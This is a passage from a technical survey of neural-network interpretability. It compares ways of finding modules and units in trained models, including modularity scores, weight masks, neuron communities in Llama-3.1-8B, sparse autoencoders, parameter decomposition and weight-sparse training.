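- They measured how similar a half's activations stayed when one digit remained the same and the other changed.

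| Connections each way | *Q* | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | none expected |
| about 1,760 | 0.35 | little or none |
| about 1,100 | 0.40 | begins to rise substantially by the weight count |
| about 100 | 0.49 | begins to rise by the other two measures |

A network can therefore have 70% of the highest possible *Q* and almost no division of labour. The halves needed to exchange only one bit, but training did not penalise them for exchanging more. The thresholds come from one small network and may not hold elsewhere, but they make it risky to infer separate jobs from a value like 0.283, which Wang found for five groups of heads in GPT-2 small. The maximum for five equal groups is 0.8.

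*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing clusterability, which means training a network so that its wiring divides into groups, lowered accuracy and did not give the groups meaningful roles in the task. Its alternative method rewards the network for using few groups on each input and different groups on different inputs. This produced groups whose activity correlated with the class of the input, with nearly the original accuracy.

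### Comparing clusters with random groups

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested groups of neurons that spectral clustering had found in ordinary image classifiers. The clustering used either the network's weights or correlations between neurons' activations. The researchers split every group by layer and compared each piece with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

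They called a group important if removing it lowered accuracy, and coherent if its neurons responded to a common feature. Two numbers summarise how the groups compare with random ones. The Fisher statistic is the average of −log *p* over the groups. Here *p* is a group's rank among its random counterparts, from near 0 for the most important to near 1 for the least. For random groups, the statistic would average 0.98. The effect measure is the average of 2*x*/(*x* + μ), where *x* is the damage from removing the group and μ is the average damage from removing its random counterparts, so it is 1 when the two are equal.

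The Fisher statistic can be well above chance even when the average rank is exactly in the middle. For example, if half of the groups rank first (*p* = 0.025) and half rank last (*p* = 0.975), the statistic is 1.86. The table shows the importance of groups found by clustering the weights of the whole network.

| Network and dataset | Fisher statistic | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 |
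| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

Clustering found a larger number of highly important groups than chance would, but in three of the five networks the typical group mattered less than a random one. A single group would score 0.68 if removing it did about half as much damage as removing its counterparts.

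To test coherence, Hod and colleagues generated an image for each group that excited all its neurons as strongly as possible. Most kinds of group responded more strongly to their image than random groups did to theirs. The largest differences came from VGG groups formed from neurons with correlated activations. This is unsurprising, since such neurons already tend to respond to the same images. In VGG-16, groups found from the weights alone also responded more strongly, though with effect measures of only 1.04 to 1.08.

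Hod and colleagues removed groups of units in 20 combinations of network and clustering method. In all 20, the damage was, on average, spread more evenly across classes than when they removed random groups, so the groups did not specialise in particular classes. Their method does not identify what a group does, so they present it as a way to screen for groups worth studying.

### Starting from the job

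An inspector can also choose a job and search for the weights that do it. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network and learned a mask that keeps or removes each weight without rescaling it. Every weight starts with a 90% chance of being kept. Training adjusts these chances so that the network does one subtask well, with a penalty for keeping weights, and finally marks each weight as kept or removed. The weights that remain are the module for that subtask.

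Csordás and colleagues masked weights because two jobs can share a neuron but use different connections to and from it. Testing the network with only the module shows whether the module is sufficient for its subtask. Inverting the mask removes only the module, which shows whether that subtask needs it and whether other subtasks do.

In one experiment, networks had to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, both modulo 100, using separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. The table gives the accuracy of a feedforward network and an LSTM, which processes its input over several time steps. Guessing would give 1% accuracy.

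| Weights kept | Feedforward, *a* + *b* | Feedforward, *c* + *d* | LSTM, *a* + *b* | LSTM, *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except that module | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Module for *c* + *d* | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| All except that module | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

This is a clear double dissociation, but both modules perform addition. The networks learned it twice, whereas a well-designed modular program would reuse one adder. Someone who has explained one module still has to examine the other.

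In networks trained to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the addition and multiplication modules shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. When only the addition module was kept, the feedforward network tended to add on multiplication problems. The LSTM tended to produce invalid answers, so its two operations were probably more intertwined.

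A mask might create a module rather than find one. Béna and Goodman point out that masks can pick out well-performing subnetworks even in networks with random, untrained weights. They checked that their own masks worked substantially better in trained networks. The inverted mask is also a partial safeguard, because if a mask has put weights to a new use, the intact network need not depend on them.

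In image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues found sets of weights whose removal sharply lowered accuracy on a single class. Hod and colleagues found no such specialisation in their clusters. The two results are compatible because Csordás and colleagues used masks to search for class-specific weights, while Hod and colleagues grouped whole neurons without regard to class.

### Similar inputs or similar effects

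Grouping units by function requires a definition of when two units have similar functions. They might respond to similar inputs or have similar effects on the output. Consider four units and two independent inputs, *x* and *y*:

- Units 1 and 2 both copy *x*, and units 3 and 4 both copy *y*.
- The first output adds units 1 and 3, and the second output adds units 2 and 4.

Grouping the units by input gives {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while grouping them by effect gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Each division is correct under its own definition, but no single division into two groups matches both.

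Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained 249 small networks on handwritten digits and scored the similarity of every pair of units within a layer in eight ways. Four measures, such as the covariance of activations, used the units' responses to inputs. The other four used the units' influence on the outputs or the loss. For each measure, an algorithm searched for the grouping with the highest *Q*.

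Measures of the same kind usually agreed about which units belonged together, but measures of different kinds agreed little. This disagreement was slightly stronger in untrained networks, so training had not caused it. The result comes from layers of only 64 units, and Lange and colleagues say it is not obvious that recognising digits has a meaningful modular solution.

They had also expected dropout to lower *Q* by spreading functions over more units, but it raised *Q* more than any other setting they varied. The number of groups hardly changed. Instead, the units within a group became near-copies of one another, probably so that one could replace another that dropout had silenced. A high *Q* can therefore reflect redundancy, which the researchers say has little to do with the ordinary idea of a module. They suggest that this effect may also explain why dropout made the wiring more clusterable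 in the experiments by Filan and colleagues.

### Neuron communities in a language model

Most of these experiments used small networks or jobs chosen in advance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched for groups in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer language model, without specifying what the groups should do. The team, mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, used ten million prompts to find candidate groups and another ten million to test them.

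The search begins with attribution, an estimate of how much each MLP neuron affects the model's most likely next token:

score = | activation × slope |

The slope is the rate at which the token's log-probability changes with the neuron's activation. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.3 scores 0.6, which is roughly how much the log-probability would fall if the activation dropped to zero. One forward and one backward pass score every neuron, whereas ablating them one at a time would take a run for each. For every prompt, the researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. As a check, they ranked the neurons of layer 18 on arithmetic prompts. The top 40 included 61% to 93% of the neurons that another study had linked to arithmetic, depending on the kind of problem.

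The researchers next drew an edge between neurons that often score highly on the same prompts. Neurons that score highly on many prompts often overlap by chance, so the strength of an edge is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count of shared prompts exceeds what the neurons' individual frequencies predict. If two unrelated neurons each score highly on 1% of ten million prompts, they should share about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. The researchers required a z-score of at least 8, which in this case means at least about 1,250 shared prompts.

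The Leiden algorithm then divides this co-occurrence graph into communities. Each pair of neurons in the same community adds the strength of their edge minus a constant γ to the score, and the algorithm searches for the division with the highest total. Suppose the edge between neurons A and B has strength 200, as does the edge between B and C, but the edge between A and C has strength 20. With γ = 64, grouping all three scores 420 − 192 = 228, while grouping only A and B, or only B and C, scores 136. With γ = 128, the three score 36 and either of those pairs scores 72, so one neuron is left out. With γ = 256, every pair scores below zero, so all three stay separate. Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm with six values of γ from 32 to 1,024, pooled the results, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which score highly on more than a fifth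 of prompts.

Finally, the researchers tested the communities by zero-ablating them at the last token of each prompt. A community may span many layers, so they tested it on different sets of its layers. To count as an explanation, a community had to pass three tests on the same prompt and set of layers. Each test measured the KL divergence between the intact and ablated predictions.

| Test | MLP neurons zeroed in the chosen layers | Required KL divergence |
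|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | the community | at least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | all except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | all except the community and the always-on neurons | at most 0.2 |

If the intact model was certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability fell to about 50%, and 0.2 means that it fell to about 82%. The layer test rules out cases where the prediction hardly depends on the MLPs in those layers, since keeping almost any group of neurons would then seem sufficient.

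### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community of six neurons, each in a different layer from 2 to 14, makes the model more likely to predict a word beginning with a vowel after "an". The intact model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial". The researchers tested the community on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", and did not limit these to prompts on which it had passed the tests.

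| Zeroed in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| All MLP neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 |
| All except the six neurons and the four always-on ones | 0.053 |

In the last row, only ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in these layers remain, and the prediction hardly changes. Removing six random neurons also had almost no effect on most prompts. Removing the six community neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the MLP neurons in the same layers, so the other neurons probably push the prediction towards wrong words once the six are gone. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, ablating one circuit did more damage than ablating every attention head.

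Shilov and colleagues then tried all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts. They ablated the rest of the six layers, except for the always-on neurons.

| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Only the layer-14 neuron | 0.68 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

Removing any one member, even the layer-14 neuron that alone recovers most of the behaviour, does almost nothing. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 raises the divergence to 0.65, and also removing the one in layer 12 raises it to 2.20. The researchers call this "redundant voting". An inspector who ablated these neurons one at a time would dismiss all six, although together they are necessary. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raises the divergence from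 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much of the model the communities explain

On 10.3% of the test prompts, some community passed all three tests for at least one layer. The share was 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. With communities limited to 16 neurons, 6.7% of prompts had at least one layer explained.

With thousands of communities and several sets of layers to try, some will pass by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers swapped neurons between communities within each layer, which kept every community's size and layers the same. In a separate run with about a tenth as many prompts, the shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts for at least one layer, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Some of the shuffled communities may pass because of a single neuron with a large effect. The 2.9% baseline applies only to the one-layer figure, so it can't be compared with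 the 3.3% for twelve layers.

"Explained" here means only that a community accounts for what the MLPs in certain layers contribute at the last token. Attention and all the other layers remain intact and may do much of the computation. Most of the communities have simple jobs. A language model sorted those found with γ = 256 and labelled 42% as completing common phrases and another 20% as suppressing or promoting particular tokens. Only 4% involved retrieval or computation. Grammar accounted for 3% of communities but 15% of the prompts covered. The researchers warn that these labels may be inaccurate.

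### Neurons that belong to more than one group

At each value of γ, Leiden puts every neuron in exactly one community. In the example with neurons A, B and C, B is equally close to A and C, so at γ = 128 the algorithm has to pair it arbitrarily with one of them. If B works with A on one job and with C on another, the division misrepresents at least one of those jobs. Pooling the results for several values of γ allows some overlap, but each division still separates neurons that may work together.

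Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, make exclusive membership part of the definition. They record how strongly each neuron in a Qwen2.5 model responds to each text in a sample, then assign every neuron and every text to exactly one of *K* modules. The algorithm moves neurons and texts between modules for as long as this raises a score, the product of two terms. One is the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own module. The other is a balance term:

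*B* = *K* / sum over all modules of 1/(neurons × texts)

*B* is 50 for two modules with 50 neuron-text pairs each, but only about 2 if one module has 99 pairs and the other has 1. Without this term, the search could produce one huge module and many tiny ones.

The resulting modules had recognisable themes, such as programming, mathematics and writing. With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier using only each module's average activation identified a text's category 75.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the best of five standard clustering methods. In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues judge the modules by such predictions and by how strongly neurons respond to their module's texts, not by ablation. The algorithm maximises the strength of those responses, so strong responses are weak evidence of separate modules. The predictions show that a module's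 activity carries information about the topic, but not that the model needs the module to handle that topic.

The balance term also rules out small groups like the six neurons for "an". Yu and colleagues describe putting each neuron in only one group as a simplification that gives the neuron its primary function, and suggest looking for its other functions afterwards. But in a network with superposition, a neuron may have no primary function. Csordás and colleagues avoid this problem by training a separate mask for each job, since different masks can keep the same weight. However, their inversion test works only when the modules do not overlap, because removing a shared weight damages both jobs.

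### Errors that group tests inherit from ablation

Shilov and colleagues use zero ablation, which can do damage just by removing a constant, as with the neuron that always outputs 5. The risk is especially high in the sufficiency test because it zeroes nearly every MLP neuron in a layer, so a real community could fail it. Keeping the always-on neurons may prevent some of this damage, but then the community is not sufficient by itself.

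Self-repair can cause the necessity test to miss a community. A completely dormant backup never enters the graph, because its attribution score is zero. The six neurons for "an" are replaceable, but the method could find them because they are not dormant.

Passing the tests doesn't show that a group has only one job either. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full "an" community passed, 99.7% ended in the article "an". But this count excludes any prompts where the same neurons are necessary but depend on neurons outside the community, because they would fail the sufficiency test there. A double dissociation would require removing the community and checking that unrelated predictions survive.

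### "No module found" and "no module exists"

No community passed for about 90% of the test prompts, but this does not show that the model handles those prompts without small groups of neurons. Shilov and colleagues list other possible reasons: there may have been too few relevant prompts, the attribution scores may have missed the right neurons, or the division into communities may have separated them. Their method also analyzes only the last token, so it misses groups that work across several positions. Testing too few values of γ is an unlikely reason, because increasing the number from six to 14 raised coverage only from 10.28% to 10.37%.

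Showing that no module exists would require ruling out every possible group, and there are too many to test. Even a layer of 64 neurons can be divided into two groups in about 9 × 10¹⁸ ways. The modules may also not be groups of neurons. Suppose a network stores two independent quantities, *a* and *b*, in two neurons with activations *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Zeroing either neuron damages both quantities. But subtracting the average of the two activations, which is *a*, from each leaves *b* and −*b*. This removes *a* and preserves *b*, so the two jobs can be separated even though each neuron is involved in both.

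*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) found this in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. Earlier researchers had concluded that the networks using tanh, a smooth activation function, lacked modular structure. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks with no shared requirements: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They scored each division of a network into groups of units by how selectively removing the groups impaired one task and spared the other. A score of 0 meant no double dissociation.

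| Way of dividing the tanh network | Score |
|---|---|
| Neurons, sorted by their activity in each task | 0.00 |
| Neurons, with a search for the best assignment | 0.08 |
| Perpendicular directions | 0.37 |
| Directions at any angle, within limits | 0.47 |

The searches for directions found a separation that the searches over neurons had missed. A wider search is also more likely to succeed by chance, so it needs a null model that allows the same freedom, such as the same search in an untrained network. Saha and colleagues scored the divisions by ablation on data they had not used to find them. For vision and language models, they instead checked whether related inputs lay close together in each set of directions. This check shows that information about an image's content is separable from information about its style, for example, but not that the model uses the two separately.

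## Looking for units that separate better than neurons

When an inspector finds no modules, the network's functions may be entangled, or the inspector may have divided the network into the wrong units, as in the recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues studied. Some researchers therefore look for better units, either by training a second network to find new directions in activation space or by dividing the weights. Another group argues that neurons work well enough if measured properly. Researchers at OpenAI have instead trained networks whose parts are easier to separate from the start.

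Some of these approaches explain the trained network itself, while others explain a simpler substitute that behaves much like it. A substitute can be easy to understand because it leaves out whatever made the original network difficult.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy the activations of the first through one wide hidden layer. Given a list of activations *x*, it computes a much longer list of feature activations *f* and rebuilds an approximation *x*′ from them:

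*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x*′ = *Df* + *b*

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, and *b* and *c* are lists of adjustable constants. Each column of *D* is a direction of length 1 that stands for one feature. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x*′‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of *f*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero on any one input. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest features.

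This can separate features that share neurons. An early autoencoder found more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In the example of three features stored in two neurons, an autoencoder with the three triangle directions as its columns would pick out the right feature whenever only one is present, which no grouping of the two neurons can do.

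The penalty also distorts the result in this example. When only feature 1 is present, setting *f*₁ to 1 would rebuild the activations perfectly, but the training loss, (1 − *f*₁)² + λ*f*₁, is lowest at *f*₁ = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, *f*₁ is 0.9, so the reconstruction is missing a tenth of the signal.

The penalty can also lead an autoencoder to learn features that the network does not have. When features 1 and 2 occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). Rebuilding them exactly from the two true features takes two activations of 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. A fourth direction pointing at (0.5, 0.87) needs only one activation of 1, which gives a penalty of λ. If the pair occurs often, an autoencoder with spare capacity may therefore learn a feature for the combination. Similarly, larger autoencoders tend to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call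 feature splitting.

The reconstruction error contains whatever the features fail to capture, and it has no labels. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report that replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features raised the loss to about what it had been after 10% of the original training compute. The last 90% of training lowers the loss only slightly, so the error may be small in absolute terms, but it could still contain much of what distinguishes a strong model from a weaker one.

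### Interpretable features in random networks

A feature can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and, as a control, on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), while others had random embeddings too.

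To score a feature, a language model first wrote an explanation of it from examples. It then read texts in which some tokens were marked, and used only the explanation to judge whether those tokens activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control, where the researchers ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise at every occurrence. A likely reason is that text is easy to describe before any network processes it. A network with random weights still turns the word "Tuesday" into a consistent pattern, which an autoencoder can find as a "Tuesday" feature, but the control removes that consistency. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve the sparse structure of their input or even add to it,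 but they leave the explanation open.

Another measure, the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, did differ between the trained and random models. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features respond to broader categories. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way, because their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

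Heap and colleagues write that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, and they call the usual scores useful but insufficient. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and earlier studies of one-layer transformers and of models trained on chess games had found clear differences between trained and random networks. Even a random network performs a simple computation, which an autoencoder might describe correctly. But a high average score cannot show that a particular feature matters to the trained network. To show that, an inspector has to change the feature and measure the effect.

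### Dividing the weights

Even a perfect list of features would not explain how the weights compute one feature from another. Parameter decomposition therefore splits the weights into components that add up to the original network, and aims to use as few of them as possible on any one input.

Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025 as attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), according to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026). APD estimates how much each component contributes to the output on a given example, keeps only the top few, and trains the components so that these are enough (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). Each component is as large as the whole network, so a hundred components need as much memory as a hundred copies of the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun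 and Sharkey, 2025) called APD impractical because of the computation it requires and its sensitivity to training settings.

Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), divides each weight matrix into much smaller components:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Component *c* measures how far the input points along the direction *v*_c and writes that amount along the direction *u*_c. The matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so the method can also handle superposition.

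Suppose a layer turns the input (*x*, *y*) into (2*x* + *y*, *x* + 2*y*). Here are two ways to divide it:

| | First component's output | Second component's output |
|---|---|---|
| By input neuron | (2*x*, *x*) | (*y*, 2*y*) |
| By sum and difference | (1.5(*x* + *y*), 1.5(*x* + *y*)) | (0.5(*x* − *y*), −0.5(*x* − *y*)) |

Both divisions add up to the original layer. If every input is (1, 1) or (1, −1), the division by neuron needs both components every time, but the division by sum and difference needs only one. If every input is (1, 0) or (0, 1), the reverse is true. The best division therefore depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

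### Removing components in any combination

SPD trains another network to decide which components an input needs. For every token, this network gives each component an importance *g* between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies each component by a random number between *g* and 1, runs the original network with these altered weights and penalises any change in the output. A component with an importance of 1 therefore stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 may be fully present, partly present or absent, and the output should stay the same whatever mix of such components remains. A second penalty keeps the importances low.

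This is stricter than removing all the unneeded components at once. If two components add +1 and −1 to the same activation, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so SPD has to count both as important. The same rule discourages feature splitting. If training divided one mechanism into many narrow copies and marked only one as important on each input, the other copies could all be present together and ruin the output.

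Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues made the test harder in 2026 with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which uses random multipliers but also searches for those that do the most damage. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million lie outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. The method used 9,972 of the 38,912 components available to it, and an average of 205 on each token. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many components available, the number it used hardly changed.

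| What runs | Loss on text | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Components multiplied at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Removing components at random changes the output less than scaling them by multipliers chosen to do the most damage. After 20 steps of searching for such multipliers, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. The strict condition therefore holds only approximately. Bushnaq and colleagues add that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

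Some components span several attention heads. In the second layer, one component helps determine what the heads look for and another helps determine which positions match. Both are active on nearly every token, and together they make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the first sharply reduced this attention. An inspector who treated each head as a unit would have split this function among several heads.

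### Six components or 150

After "The princess lost", the four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that keeps this prediction likely when everything else is removed. They found six, which form two paths. One carries the information that a princess is female forward to the next token, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Running only these six components raised the probability of "her" to 0.895.

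But when the researchers let the other components vary and searched for the worst combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set needed 150 components to withstand such a search, and even then the worst case lowered the probability to 0.443. The six components make "her" likely but do not suppress the competing predictions that other components can produce.

Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in most work that finds a circuit by removing everything else at once. The six neurons for "an" passed a sufficiency test of this kind. The test shows that they are enough when the other neurons are removed, but the intact model never runs in that state.

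### How large a network

By late 2026, the answer to how large a network researchers had decomposed depended on which of the original conditions one required.

| Method | Largest network | What it divides | Original conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 4 layers, 28 million parameters | all attention and MLP matrices | kept, approximately |
| Targeted decomposition | 12 layers, 85 million parameters | what the model uses on two prompts | kept only for those prompts |
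| Activation-supported decomposition | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | all 72 attention and MLP matrices | relaxed |
| Activation-supported decomposition | Qwen-3-8B, 8 billion parameters | one matrix | relaxed |

The parameter counts in the first two rows leave out the token tables. The method in the last two rows comes from *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026). It pairs each weight component with a feature of the residual stream, and the component is active only on tokens where that feature is active. Training compares the active components' output with the output of the matrix they belong to, so it does not have to trace every error back from the model's final output. Unlike VPD, the method does not require that the components add up to the weights or that they can be removed in any combination.

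Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on one matrix in each of three models. In one test, a language model had to pick the odd one out among five examples, four of which activated the same component, so random guessing would score 0.2. In another, they removed the components that most affected a chosen feature and measured how much that feature changed relative to others. They divided this by the same measure for randomly removed components, so a ratio of 1 means the edit was no more precise than a random one.

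| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, activation-supported | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Odd one out, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Editing ratio, activation-supported | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Editing ratio, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The editing results matter more than scores based on how easily a language model can recognise a pattern, because the result from random networks is a reason to distrust such scores. The comparison comes from the developers of one of the two methods, and it applied VPD to a single matrix, which is not how Bushnaq and colleagues used it. In their four-layer model, VPD components did about as well as features from other methods on a similar odd-one-out test, once they ignored importances below 0.1.

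Cao and colleagues decomposed all of GPT-2 small and recovered parts of the Mary-and-John circuit at a finer scale than whole heads. In one S-inhibition head, removing a single pair of components from the weights largely suppressed the head's attention to the repeated name. Other parts stayed coarse. In an induction head, they found a component for "token after a name" but none for "token after John".

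Repeated runs of a decomposition method should agree if the network has one correct division. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that two full VPD decompositions of the same four-layer model, started from different random seeds, only partly agreed. When they paired each component with its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for both the reading and the writing directions, where 1 means identical.

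### The case for neurons

Neurons have an advantage over all of these units because finding them takes no extra training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers gave up on neurons partly because of how they measured them. The team compared neurons with autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B on choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each kind of unit, they ranked the units by estimated importance, kept the top ones and set the rest to their averages.

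They scored each circuit by the margin between the right verb form and the wrong one:

faithfulness = (margin with only the circuit − margin with no units) / (margin of the intact model − margin with no units)

"No units" means that every unit is set to its average. If the margin is 4 for the intact network, 0.5 with no units and 3.65 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.9. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, which should give a score near 0.

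Two changes in method closed the gap between neurons and autoencoder features. The first was to measure the neurons themselves, before the MLP's last matrix mixes them, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had treated each number in the MLP's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream, as a neuron. Each of these numbers is a mixture of all the neurons in the layer, and the residual stream has no natural axes.

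Second, they changed how they estimated importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the slope of the output at several points as a unit's activation moves from a baseline to its actual value. This can fail where the network rescales its activations. If a single activation is divided by its own size, 3 becomes 3/3 = 1 and 4 becomes 4/4 = 1, so the slope is zero and the activation seems irrelevant. RelP, the alternative, holds the divisor fixed at 3. The slope is then 1/3, and multiplying it by the activation gives 1, the whole output. RelP treats other nonlinear steps in a similar way and needs only one backward pass, compared with ten in Arora and colleagues' version of integrated gradients. They still ran the final tests on the unaltered model.

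With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, and the neuron circuits were as small and faithful as the autoencoder ones. The autoencoder circuits could include the reconstruction error as a unit whenever it ranked highly enough, so part of such a circuit may have no interpretation.

Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 high-scoring neurons, selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six clusters, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening the clusters changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" cluster, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital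 to the state.

These results show that a small number of neurons can control a behaviour, but not that each neuron has only one function. Even in the Dallas example, the cluster labels are only approximate. A neuron in the "Dallas" cluster responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" cluster responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The neuron communities that Shilov and colleagues found in a similar model are one way to reduce that number.

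*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) cites studies in which learned features scored as more interpretable than neurons on standard tests. Transcoders, which imitate an MLP with a wider, sparser layer, scored higher still. But the paper's subtitle is "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise", so transcoder features and neurons may differ less than their scores suggest.

Arora and colleagues suggest that newer MLP designs, in which one set of activations multiplies another, may let a network store more features without using more neurons on each input. If so, neurons may be better units in Llama than in older models such as GPT-2.

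### Training with few connections

Training for clusterability moves a network's weights into groups the researcher has chosen. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead forced most weights to be zero throughout training, without choosing which ones. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so an inspector can follow them one at a time.

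They tested the resulting models on simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many units as they could without losing the behaviour. The remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, dense models with a similar loss on text. In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron responds to any quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

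Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability. Making the weights sparser simplified the circuits but made the models less capable. Larger models eased this trade-off, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult.

Sparse wiring also does not make every connection understandable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that only 12% to 31% of the weights in such a model have a single short description of what they are for.

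To apply the method to models that are already trained, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. An inspector can then change an interpretable unit in the sparse model and pass the change across a bridge to see whether the dense model responds as expected. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

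### The original network or a substitute

| Method | What it describes | What it adds or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | an approximation of the original activations | the reconstruction error |
| Parameter decomposition | the original weights, if the components add up to them | a separate network decides which components each input needs |
| Neuron circuits | the original neurons and weights | the neurons outside the circuit |
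| Weight-sparse training | a different network | any link to a dense model has to come from a bridge |

Adding an autoencoder's error back to its reconstruction restores the model's original behavior but explains no more of it. VPD has a similar problem. All its components together nearly match the original network, but the roughly 205 that an inspector would study on a given token perform noticeably worse, and nothing in the original network selects them. Neuron circuits involve no such approximation until the inspector ablates the rest of the network, but each neuron may have several functions.

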